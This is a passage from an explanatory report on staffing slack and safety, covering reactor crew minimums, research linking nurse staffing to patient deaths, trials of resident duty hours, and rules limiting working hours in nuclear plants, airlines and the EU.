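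The board put more weight on decisions made long before that night. The FAA had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway approach, had not acted on data and recommendations about the danger, and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The helicopter's crew also failed to keep clear of the jet. A separate helicopter controller might have prevented the collision, but would not have removed the hazard.

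The collision is also poor evidence for a simple headcount rule. An assistant controller and a supervisor were also working in the tower, and the board criticized the lack of a process for assessing risks as they developed. The tower could have met a rule requiring some number of controllers in the building that evening. A useful rule would have had to specify which jobs needed their own person, and at what level of traffic.

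### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to such a rule. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m), whose staffing table dates from 1983, sets the minimum number of licensed operators per shift based on how many reactors a site has, how many are running and how many control rooms they use. Senior operators hold a higher license and direct the others. These are the minimums when every reactor is running.

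| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total | Total per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3.3 |

A second reactor requires one more operator if it shares the first reactor's control room, and three more if it has its own. People in one room can share their slack by helping each other. Fewer people are also needed when less can go wrong, so a single reactor that is shut down needs only two. While a reactor is running, the regulation also requires a senior operator in the control room and a licensed operator at the controls at all times.

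After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which operators misread what was happening in the reactor, the commission also required an adviser with engineering training on each shift. The adviser operated no controls and was there to help the crew understand unusual events, a role close to the conceptual slack that Schulman described. In 1985 the commission let plants give the role to a senior operator already on the shift. Plants that did this kept the expertise with one fewer person on shift, and in an emergency the adviser might also be the one giving orders.

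Newer designs do not fit the table, which covers at most three reactors, with no more than two per control room. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which operators in a single control room would run up to 12 small reactors. Six ordinary control rooms with two reactors each would need 30 licensed operators. NuScale first proposed six operators, and in 2021 the commission accepted a plan for three, with no separate technical adviser.

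NuScale argued that its reactors give operators much more time. The reactors are designed to cool themselves after an accident without pumps or outside power, and operators need to take no action in the accidents that the commission requires designers to plan for. In Perrow's terms, the designers had loosened the coupling, and they wanted approval for a smaller crew on that basis. The company also had to show that three people could cope, so it put crews in a full simulator and gave them demanding situations, including trouble in several reactors at once. Observers checked whether the crews completed their tasks in time, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood what was happening.

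A simulator can test rare emergencies without waiting for them, which railroads and airlines cannot do with accident records. But crews in a test know that something is about to happen, while real operators may work months of quiet shifts before an emergency. The designers also choose the emergencies, so the test can omit one that nobody imagined. No commercial plant of this design has operated yet, so there is no operating record to compare with the tests.

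### How firm the floors are

| | How the number is set | How to go lower | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight trains | Two, with exceptions for smaller railroads | Notice for many small railroads, approval for large ones | Teamwork research and accounts of close calls |
| Airliners | At least two, more if the workload requires it | An exemption or a change in the rule | Medical records and workload tests |
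| Control towers | A target for each facility | A supervisor combines positions | Accident investigations |
| Nuclear reactors | A table based on reactors and control rooms | An exemption, usually backed by simulator tests | Simulator tests and task analysis |

Who can grant an exception to a crew minimum matters as much as the minimum itself. A railroad or reactor owner has to persuade a regulator, which doesn't run trains or sell electricity and has weeks or months to consider the request. A tower supervisor has to decide within minutes and is also responsible for keeping traffic moving. Nuclear plant licenses do typically allow a shift to be one person short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, but the plant must start looking for a replacement immediately.

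None of these industries has good evidence on how many accidents its minimum crew prevents, partly because the minimums themselves limit comparison. Every large airline flies with two pilots, so there are no similar airlines flying with one, and the railroads that use one-person crews are mostly small and slow. Regulators have instead reasoned from what the second person does and how often the first one fails. That reasoning is strongest for pilots, because illnesses can be counted and an airliner cannot stop in midair. It is weaker for freight trains, because an alerter can stop the train if the engineer collapses, and much of the argument is about mistakes that a conductor might or might not catch.

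The rules also set the number of people regardless of how much those people can do. Two exhausted pilots satisfy a crew minimum, which is why airlines have separate limits on duty hours. Most minimums also stay the same as the workload grows, unlike hospital rules that require one nurse for every few patients. The American freight rule requires two people on a short local train and on one nearly three miles long, where a conductor sent to inspect a car near the back may have to walk for an hour.

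## Nurse staffing and patient deaths

Researchers have measured the value of spare staff time better in hospitals than anywhere else, because hospitals provide evidence that railroads and airlines lack. The number of patients per nurse varies widely between hospitals and between shifts, and patients die often enough for researchers to compare death rates at different staffing levels.

### How spare time saves patients

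A patient recovering from surgery may develop pneumonia or go into shock, and survival depends partly on how soon someone notices. Nurses are on the ward day and night, while doctors are there only part of the time. Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), call nurses an "around-the-clock surveillance system" that catches problems early and gets help.

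Watching patients is also easy to skip because, unlike giving medicines and changing dressings, it has no set time. Suppose scheduled care takes 50 minutes per patient in an eight-hour shift. A nurse with four patients has 70 minutes left for each, a nurse with six has 30, and a nurse with eight has 10. Doubling the number of patients from four to eight halves the total time for each one but removes six-sevenths of the slack.

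Nurses themselves report this shortage. Before Queensland, Australia, introduced legal staffing ratios in 2016, nearly one in three nurses on its medical and surgical wards said there were too few staff to detect early signs of deterioration (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021, *RN4CAST Australia*). Walter Sermeus, who directed a survey of more than 33,000 nurses in 12 European countries, told the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference* that one in four had lacked time to watch patients properly.

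Researchers use the term "failure to rescue" for the death of a patient who has developed a complication. The measure is meant to show how well staff respond to complications such as pneumonia, which even an excellent ward cannot always prevent. In the 2002 study, which covered hospitals in Pennsylvania, 23 percent of surgical patients had a major complication, and 8.4 percent of those patients died. The researchers assumed that everyone who died had had a complication, even when the records showed none. Their figures for failure to rescue and overall mortality therefore count the same 4,535 deaths, and neither independently confirms the other.

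There is more direct evidence that nurses save patients by responding to deterioration. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that the number of registered nurses affected how often staff failed to respond when the sickest patients got worse, but the number of less-trained support workers did not.

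### Comparing hospitals

For the Pennsylvania study, 10,184 nurses reported how many patients they had cared for on their last shift. Aiken and colleagues averaged the answers for each of 168 hospitals and compared them with deaths among 232,342 surgical patients in 1998 and 1999. They adjusted for patients' conditions and for hospital size, teaching role and technology. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 12 percent).

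Of every 1,000 patients, 20 died, so the odds of death were 20 to 980, or 0.0204. Multiplying these odds by 1.07, for one more patient per nurse, gives 0.0218, or 21.4 deaths per 1,000. Each additional patient per nurse is therefore associated with about 1.4 more deaths per 1,000 patients, or one for every 730. The researchers estimated that going from four to six patients per nurse would add 2.3 deaths per 1,000. This is slightly less than twice 1.4, mainly because hospitals with four patients per nurse start from a lower death rate.

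Nobody working on a ward could notice a rise from 20 to 21.4 deaths per 1,000 patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need about 170,000 patients at each staffing level. The busiest hospital in the study treated 7,746 of these patients in 20 months, so it would need more than 36 years at each level. A manager who gives every nurse one more patient will see the savings within a month, but the hospital's own figures will probably never reveal the increase in deaths.

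Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, applied similar methods to 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals and found almost the same effect, 6.8 percent for each additional patient per nurse. The effect depended on adjusting for differences in patients and hospitals. Without those adjustments, comparisons of hospitals within each country showed no visible link between staffing and deaths. The adjustments may well be right, since well-staffed hospitals often treat sicker people. In Pennsylvania, adjusting instead cut the association from 14 percent to 7.

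Other studies of this kind mostly agree. *The association of registered nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* (2007) pooled 28 of them and found lower mortality with more registered nurses in intensive care, surgery and general medicine. But agreement among many studies adds little evidence if they share a weakness. According to *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, a 2014 review for NICE, England's health guidance body, found 35 studies that met its criteria, and almost all compared hospitals or patients at a single point in time.

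Snapshot studies can also produce implausibly large effects. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (2025) examined eight hospitals in Catalonia, Spain. The risk of death was 59 percent lower for patients who received more than 90 percent of the nursing hours their condition required. Part of this gap probably exists because sicker patients are more likely to die anyway and also need more hours, so the same number of nurses covers less of their need.

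### Comparing shifts on the same ward

Hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment or more money, and researchers cannot adjust for all such differences. Good nurses may also leave badly run hospitals, so that poor care causes low staffing. A hospital's average staffing is also a poor measure of how many nurses were on duty when a particular patient got worse.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by comparing shifts within one hospital, because the surgeons, equipment and managers stay largely the same from shift to shift. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) did this at a large American medical center, using data on 197,961 admissions and 176,696 shifts. Software estimated the nursing hours each unit's patients needed, and the researchers flagged the roughly 16 percent of shifts that fell at least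 eight hours short, the equivalent of one missing nurse.

Each short-staffed shift that a patient experienced raised the risk of death by 2 percent. Long stays could distort this result, because patients who stay longer go through more short-staffed shifts. When the researchers counted only the previous six shifts, or two days, the increase was 5 percent per shift. The hospital's death rate was 39 percent below what its mix of patients would predict, so the finding does not come from a failing institution.

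Needleman and colleagues also found a 4 percent higher risk of death for each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges. Staffing plans rarely allow for the time these take, so a ward can have every planned nurse present and still have none free. The 4 percent finding was less robust and disappeared when the researchers looked only at the previous two days.

Zaranko and colleagues compared different days on the same ward, for 53 wards in three English hospitals. One extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse lowered the odds of any patient death on the ward that day by 9.6 percent, though the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 18 percent. Low staffing had a statistically significant effect only when the team was short by more than one person. This is consistent with wards having enough slack to absorb one absence, but a study of this size could easily miss a small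 effect from one missing nurse.

Two recent studies have extended this approach to more hospitals. Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, followed 626,313 patients in four English hospital groups. During a patient's first five days, each day on a ward with fewer registered nurse hours than that ward's average raised the risk of death by 8 percent.

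Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues studied 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals for *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (2026). They matched patients who had received less nursing time than their ward's median with similar patients who had received more. The first group received an average of only 28 minutes less nursing a day, but 3.1 percent of them died, compared with 2.8 percent of the second group. Low staffing on evening and night shifts had no clear effect on deaths, but staffing varied less on those shifts, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

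The table converts the main results into deaths per 1,000 patients. The first four rows apply each study's estimate to its overall death rate, and the last compares the matched groups directly. The rows use different measures of staffing, so comparing them does not show where nurses matter most.

| Hospitals | Difference in staffing | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 168 in Pennsylvania | One more patient per nurse | From 20 to 21.4 |
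| 300 in Europe | One more patient per nurse | From 12.7 to 13.6 |
| One American medical center | One shift at least eight nursing hours short | From 19 to 19.4 |
| Four English hospital groups | One day of below-average registered nurse staffing | From 51 to 55 |
| Nine in Japan | Less nursing time than the ward's median | From 28 to 31.4 |

Comparing days on the same ward can also mislead. When a ward suddenly fills up, nursing time per patient falls, and the death rate may rise at the same time because the new arrivals are unusually sick. In the Japanese data, before matching, 20 percent of the patients who received less nursing time had come by ambulance, compared with 16 percent of the others. Matching removes the differences that hospitals record, but it can't account for what they don't record, such as a nurse's observation that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests.

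### When a law changes the ratio

A new law changes staffing for reasons unrelated to how sick the patients are. In July 2016, Queensland required 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night on medical and surgical wards. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared these hospitals with 28 others that the law did not cover, before it took effect and two years later. This design controls for lasting differences between the hospitals and any trend that affected them all.

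The odds of death fell by 11 percent in the hospitals with nurse-to-patient ratios and rose by 7 percent in the others, though that rise could have been chance. Relative to the other hospitals, the odds in those with ratios fell by about 17 percent. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the law prevented 145 deaths.

Extra nurses may not explain all of this improvement. McHugh and colleagues estimated that one fewer patient per nurse lowered the odds of death by 7 percent, so a 17 percent fall would require a very large change, about two and a half fewer patients per nurse. Among the 36 hospitals with reliable staffing figures, the number with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell only from 30 to 21. Chance or other changes between 2016 and 2018 may have contributed to the improvement. The staffing figures also came from surveys that about 30 percent of nurses answered.

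California passed a ratio law much earlier, in 1999. Interest groups had proposed limits of anywhere from three to ten patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards. The state chose six and later lowered the limit to five. WFNHP's *CODE RED Safe Staffing Lit Review* (2024), a research summary by a health workers' union, reports that the law added about half an hour of nursing per patient per day without lowering the share of registered nurses.

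The benefit to California's patients is less certain. The economists Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor, Melvin Stephens and Lowell Taylor found in 2012 that staffing improved at hospitals that had been below the required level, but the patient safety measures they examined did not. Opponents of ratios can cite this finding against Queensland's lower death rate.

In 2018, South Korea changed how it calculated hospitals' staffing grades, which increased revenue at some hospitals. The government recommended that they spend at least 70 percent of the gain on nurses' working conditions. *Effect of Nurses' Working Conditions Improvement Policy on Patient Outcomes* (Yoon and Kwon, 2026) compared 60 hospitals that received this money with 39 that did not. Deaths did not change significantly, and readmissions within a week rose by 19 percent. Hospitals could spend the money on wages or childcare as well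 as on hiring, so this is weak evidence about staffing ratios, but it suggests that extra money does little for patients unless it pays for more nurses.

### Which staff, and at what cost

Hospitals often fill gaps with cheaper or temporary workers. Zaranko and colleagues found no link between deaths and the number of support workers or agency nurses, while a senior registered nurse had about twice the effect of a junior one. Saville and colleagues, however, found that a shortage of support workers was almost as harmful as a shortage of registered nurses. They also found agency staff less effective, and estimated that filling the gaps with them would save 62 percent fewer lives than using permanent staff. Temporary nurses may be fully qualified but unfamiliar with the ward and their colleagues, so some of the slack seems to come from that familiarity.

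Saville and colleagues estimated that eliminating below-average staffing would have cost £197 per admission and prevented 6,527 of the 31,885 deaths in their data. The cost works out to £2,778 for each additional year of life in full health, far less than the £10,000 that NICE regards as exceptional value. Giving extra staff only to the sickest patients would have saved 141 lives, at more than three times the cost per healthy year. Saville and colleagues suggest that patients who are already very sick on arrival may have less to gain from early intervention than those who deteriorate later.

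They also calculated that the extra nurses would save more money than they cost if shorter stays are included. This estimate is less convincing because, in their model, patients whose first five days were all understaffed stayed 69 percent longer, which seems too much for modest shortfalls to cause. In Queensland, McHugh and colleagues likewise estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the additional nurses. Saville and colleagues cite an earlier review of 23 economic studies, most of which showed better outcomes at higher cost. All 23 were rated as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

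Even if the savings are real, the ward that hires the nurse may not keep them. Understaffing can also lead to more understaffing. In Pennsylvania, burnout was more common where nurses had more patients, and 43 percent of nurses who were burned out and dissatisfied planned to leave within a year, compared with 11 percent of those who were neither.

### The American nursing home rule

The United States briefly had a national staffing standard for nursing homes. In April 2024, the Biden administration required homes that take federal money to have a registered nurse on site at all times and provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, phased in from 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. According to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, researchers projected that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, calling the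 rule an existential threat to nursing homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025).

The Trump administration repealed the standards in December 2025, effective February 2, 2026. The health department, HHS (2025), argued that they overburdened nursing homes, especially in rural and tribal communities, and threatened access to care. Congress has also barred the government from enforcing the provisions until September 30, 2034, so a future administration would need a new law to bring them back sooner, according to *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, the official notice from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

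*Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (Olenski, Shen and colleagues, 2026), published the month before the repeal took effect, examines a different approach. Illinois paid nursing homes a bonus that rose with their staffing levels, up to $38.68 a day for each resident on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Nurse staffing rose by 12.2 percent, and the share of residents who went to the hospital within 90 days fell by about half a percentage point, or 4 percent of the average. The confidence interval for this drop only just excluded zero, and many of the other estimates were imprecise. Residents also appeared to become more independent, but homes earned more by reporting that residents needed less help, so this improvement may reflect only a change in reporting.

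### From wards to rarer disasters

A second control-room operator at the Texas City refinery might have noticed the rising liquid in time, much as a nurse with fewer patients might notice falling blood pressure. The results for temporary staff should also concern managers of plants that rely on contractors during a restart. The finding on patient turnover suggests that plants should staff for startups and shift changes as well as steady operation.

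Nobody can use the 7 percent figure to estimate how much a second operator would reduce the risk of an explosion. Nurses get constant practice at rescue because patients deteriorate every day, while a reactor crew may go years without a real emergency. A death from a missed case of pneumonia usually doesn't affect other patients, but in a tightly coupled plant one failure can quickly set off others. Extra staff also cannot replace missing equipment, such as the flare that the Texas City refinery never installed.

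In other workplaces, the effect of a staffing change may also depend more on the starting level. In Pennsylvania, each additional patient per nurse had about the same effect whether nurses started with few patients or many. In a control room, adding a second operator might matter a great deal and adding a fifth hardly at all.

Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of patients to measure the effect of nurse staffing, even though about 2 percent of them died. Railroads have far fewer serious accidents to count, so the lack of proof that one-person crews are more dangerous is only weak evidence that they are safe.

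## Fatigue and limits on working hours

An employer short of staff can meet a minimum staffing rule by giving its existing workers longer hours. The roster looks full, but the people on it are less alert and hardly anyone is left to call in.

Suppose a plant has one job that somebody must do around the clock, or 168 hours a week. The table shows the average hours each person works as the team gets smaller.

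| People trained for the job | Normal week | One person absent | Two people absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 hours | 42 hours | 56 hours |
| 4 | 42 hours | 56 hours | 84 hours |
| 3 | 56 hours | 84 hours | 168 hours |

All three teams fill every shift in a normal week, so a manager who checks only for empty shifts would see no difference. The team of five can lose two people for a while and cope. In the team of three, one absence leaves two people alternating 12-hour shifts with no days off. The slack in the team of five is the extra hours its members could work but normally don't, and a team that already works long hours has fewer of them left to cover absences.

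### How fatigue builds up

Fatigue depends mainly on time awake, the body clock and sleep debt. The need for sleep grows with each hour awake. The body clock, an internal cycle of about 24 hours, lowers alertness at night even in someone who slept during the day. Sleep debt builds up over many days of too little sleep. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review from Japan, cites research in which sleeping six hours or less a night over a long period impaired thinking as much as two days without sleep. The control-room operator at Texas City had slept that little for a month.

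Tired people react more slowly and have more lapses of attention. They also become worse at controlling impulses and judging risk, according to *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss*, a 2025 review. They may not realize how impaired they are. When Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted volunteers' sleep for two weeks, their performance kept getting worse, but they reported feeling only slightly sleepier.

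In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) compared the effects of sleep loss and alcohol. Forty volunteers repeatedly took a computer test of hand-eye coordination, once while staying awake for 28 hours and once while drinking alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours, the equivalent was about 0.10 percent. The study used only one task, and the volunteers reached 17 hours awake at night, so the body clock also contributed to the result.

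In 2003, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker combined several studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found that risk was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Risk also rose over successive nights. Compared with the first night, it was 6 percent higher on the second, 17 percent on the third and 36 percent on the fourth. Risk per hour was about 13 percent higher on 10-hour shifts and 28 percent higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour shifts.

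Another review, *Shift and night work and long working hours*, reports twice the accident risk at around 12 hours of work as at eight, which seems a much larger increase. The two findings are compatible if the doubling applies to the last hour. If the risk is constant for eight hours and then climbs in equal steps until it has doubled in the twelfth, the average over the whole shift is only 21 percent higher than over an eight-hour shift. The extra risk is concentrated at the end of the shift, when an employer may also ask someone to stay late because a colleague has not arrived.

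These figures do not prove that every workplace should use eight-hour shifts. Twelve-hour shifts need two handovers a day instead of three and give people more days off. *The Impact of 12‐Hour Versus 8‐Hour Shifts on Intensive Care Unit Nurses* found no consistent advantage for either length. Nurses tended to prefer 12-hour rosters, but the evidence on their fatigue and sleep was mixed. Employers who change shift length often change the number of nights and rest days too, so the effect of length is hard to isolate.

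### The Boston trial

The best experiments on working hours come from American hospitals, where residents, who are doctors in training, have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns, or first-year residents, in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, interns stayed overnight every third night and could be on duty for up to 34 hours in a row. The new schedule limited them to about 16 hours. Each intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new schedule in the other, in random order.

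Doctors followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in total, and recorded possible mistakes. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule the intern had worked, then judged each incident. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the new one. The difference was greatest for diagnosis, with 5.6 times as many serious errors on the traditional schedule.

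A serious error here means one that harmed a patient or could easily have done so. The rate of preventable injuries did not differ significantly, but the trial was so small that it had only an 11 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent difference in those linked to interns.

Landrigan and colleagues tested shorter shifts together with the staff and time needed to make them work. The new schedule used four interns instead of three. The three had been scheduled for a total of 231 to 243 hours a week, and the four were scheduled for 240 to 252, so the fourth intern made up almost exactly for the shorter hours. Without the fourth intern, the hospital would have lost about 22 percent of its intern coverage. The researchers also gave the interns a standard handover form and an hour of overlap in the evening to go through it with a senior resident.

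### Two large trials with flexible hours

In 2011 the ACGME, which accredits American residency programs, banned shifts longer than 16 hours for first-year residents. It provided no money for extra staff and set no firm limit on workload. Two large trials then compared programs under these rules with programs under more flexible ones.

*National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (Bilimoria, Chung and Hedges, 2016), known as the FIRST trial, randomly assigned 118 surgical programs to standard or more flexible limits on residents' working hours. About 9 percent of patients in each group died or had a serious complication. In 2017, the ACGME lifted its 16-hour limit on shifts for first-year residents, allowing them to work 24 to 28 hours in a row again.

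The iCOMPARE trial assigned 63 internal medicine programs in the same way. The flexible rules kept the 80-hour weekly limit but set no limit on shift length and required no time off between shifts. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in the flexible programs and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in the standard programs. The researchers had decided in advance to call flexible hours acceptable if they could rule out an increase in deaths of more than one percentage point compared with the standard programs. The upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points, so flexible hours narrowly met this test.

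That is a loose standard, because nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients would be a large harm. In the Pennsylvania study of nurses, one more patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of death, which among patients as sick as those in iCOMPARE would mean seven or eight more deaths per 1,000. iCOMPARE could not rule out an effect of that size. It shows that flexible hours did not cause a disastrous rise in deaths, but it does not show that long shifts are harmless.

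The flexible rules also changed sleep very little. Silber, Small and colleagues (2019), in *Sleep and alertness in a duty hour flexibility trial in internal medicine*, used motion-sensing devices to measure interns' sleep in iCOMPARE. Interns averaged 6.85 hours a day in the flexible programs and 7.03 hours in the standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes. In the Boston trial, the new schedule had added nearly an hour of sleep a day. The trials therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the later ones compared allowing long shifts with banning them, while Landrigan's team compared two specific schedules.

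### Shorter shifts with more patients

A fourth trial, called ROSTERS, came closer to explaining the conflict. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) studied six pediatric intensive care units across the United States. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less. This time the hospitals decided how to staff the shorter shifts.

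| | Long shifts | Short shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Average work week | 68.4 hours | 61.9 hours |
| Average weekly sleep | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Days with under four hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

With short shifts, residents slept more and did better on alertness tests, but they made serious errors more often. The error rate was 53 percent higher than with longer shifts, after adjustment for differences between hospitals and periods. The most likely reason is that the number of patients per resident rose by 31 percent, more than the shorter work week alone would explain.

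Errors increased at three hospitals, stayed about the same at two and fell by about three-quarters at one. Before the change, the three that got worse had the most patients per resident, and the one that improved had the fewest. One would expect this pattern if a hospital needs some slack before it can shorten shifts safely.

Workload explains these results better than the increase in handovers does, although losing information when one doctor takes over from another can cause harm. The number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six hospitals, but only three had more errors. Handovers also increased in the Boston trial, yet safety improved.

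Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* quotes Landrigan as saying it became clear that "workload was a major component", but the statistical evidence depends heavily on how the researchers grouped the data. When they adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, short shifts were associated with 46 percent fewer errors. When they sorted workloads into four groups instead, the reduction was 26 percent, and with three groups it became a 32 percent increase. The role of workload is therefore only a promising hypothesis. Nobody has yet run a trial that varies shift length and staffing separately.

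Pooling the research does not settle the question either. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomized. The randomized trials showed no significant effect on deaths. Across all study types, limits of 16 hours or less were associated with 16 percent lower odds of death, but many of the studies compared the years before and after a rule change, when medicine was improving anyway. When the reviewers dropped studies that lasted more than five years, the benefit of shorter shifts in nonsurgical specialties disappeared.

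The evidence is clearer for the doctors. After the 2011 limits, first-year residents had 24 percent fewer car crashes and over 40 percent fewer injuries from needles and other sharp objects, according to a study that Daitch and colleagues summarize. A hospital could reasonably shorten shifts for this reason alone, provided patients do not get less care as a result.

### The main rules

Governments limit working hours in different ways. The table compares the rules for American nuclear plants (part 26 of the federal nuclear regulations), American passenger airlines (part 117 of the aviation regulations) and most employees in the European Union (the Working Time Directive).

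| | Longest stretch of work | Weekly limit | Rest between shifts | Who can allow more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 16 hours in any 24 | 72 hours, with an average of about 54 | 10 hours | Managers at the plant |
| US airline pilots | 9 to 14 hours on duty in a two-pilot crew | 60 hours on duty | 10 hours | The captain and the airline, usually up to 2 hours |
| EU employees | 13 hours | Average of 48 hours | 11 hours | The employee, if national law permits |

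The airline rule adjusts the most for the body clock. It permits the shortest duty periods for pilots who start just after midnight and the longest for those who start in the morning. Pilots must also declare before each flight that they are fit to fly. This puts some responsibility on pilots, who may be least able to judge their fitness when they are tired, as Van Dongen's volunteers demonstrated.

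The nuclear rule covers people who operate the reactor, maintain important safety equipment, guard the site or have certain emergency duties. eCFR's *Work hours* also requires a break of at least 34 hours in every nine days, which would have prohibited the 29 straight shifts at Texas City. Plants do not have to count shift handover time, so a careful handover doesn't use up anyone's permitted hours.

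The European rule has the lowest weekly limit, 48 hours, but averages hours over a long period, normally four months. Europe's top court ruled in 2000 and 2003 that time on call at a hospital counts as work even if the doctor is asleep. Hospitals that had treated those hours as rest then needed more doctors, and several governments responded by letting doctors opt out of the limit. The rule took full effect for doctors in training in 2009.

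A little experimental evidence supports limiting the working week to 48 hours. *Healthy working time arrangements for healthcare personnel and patients* describes a trial that cut some doctors' weeks from 56 hours to 48. Researchers checked more than 400 patient records and found significantly fewer errors in the group with shorter weeks, but only 19 doctors took part in the trial.

### Averages, waivers and exemptions

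A limit on average weekly hours still allows people to work far more than that average for weeks at a time. The nuclear industry's limit of 54 hours a week, averaged over six weeks, allows four 72-hour weeks if the person works only 36 hours in total over the other two. The industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had asked to average over three months, according to the Federal Register (2011). That would have allowed nine 72-hour weeks in a row. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the 54-hour average but shortened the period to six weeks.

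The limits are also looser when a reactor is shut down for refueling or repairs, which is when plants have the most work. For the first 60 days, plants must give operators only three days off in every 15, so operators on 12-hour shifts can average 67 hours a week. Maintenance workers must get one day off in seven, so on the same shifts they can work 72 hours a week. Reactor operators have less to control during a shutdown, but a maintenance mistake can stay hidden until the plant is running again.

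Plants can grant their own waivers of the work-hour limits. Under eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions*, a manager must decide that the extra hours are necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem or to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker, normally face to face and no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The plant must record its reasons and should use waivers only for situations it could not reasonably have controlled.

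These conditions are sensible, but an understaffed plant will face more situations that only a waiver can solve. The supervisor may have to choose between a tired operator and none. A good defense against this is the rule's requirement that plants review their waivers every year to judge whether they have enough staff. Frequent waivers are a sign that the plant is using overtime in place of slack.

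The regulator can go further and exempt a plant from the limits. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the NRC offered exemptions to plants that used other methods to manage fatigue. By April 2020 it had allowed six plants to schedule 12-hour days for two weeks straight, according to Bloomberg's *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers*. The plants had to keep running and could not train new operators in a month, so the exemptions may have been the best choice. They also meant that healthy workers would make up for the lack of spare staff by working longer and sleeping less.

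The NRC also grants exemptions for less dramatic reasons. In January 2026 it let certain workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan work under the looser shutdown limits for 60 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026) reports another exemption for periods in March and April. Together, the two temporary exemptions allowed longer hours during much of four months.

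The NRC also proposed changes to the fatigue rules in 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they would add an exception for times when outside conditions force staff to stay on site. A severe storm might be one such condition. The wider changes are meant to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*.

### Where the shortage goes

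When a limit cuts working hours and the employer hires nobody, the remaining staff time has to cover more work, or the work has to be passed to others or put off. In ROSTERS, each resident took on more patients. Daitch and colleagues cite an earlier review in which work passed from junior residents to senior ones. A factory might postpone maintenance, and no one would notice for months.

Work can also move to people whom the limits do not cover. The original petition for the nuclear rule would have covered everyone in the plants' drug and alcohol testing programs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. Industry representatives objected that many of these people were very unlikely to cause an accident. For example, if a tired engineer miscalculated the load on an emergency generator, a second engineer would check the work and a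 third person would approve it. The regulator narrowed the rule. The argument is reasonable if the second and third people are rested, but the rule does not ensure that they are. Airline rules have a similar gap. The Federal Aviation Administration exempted cargo airlines after estimating that the costs would exceed the benefits, so cargo pilots fly under older, looser limits, often at night.

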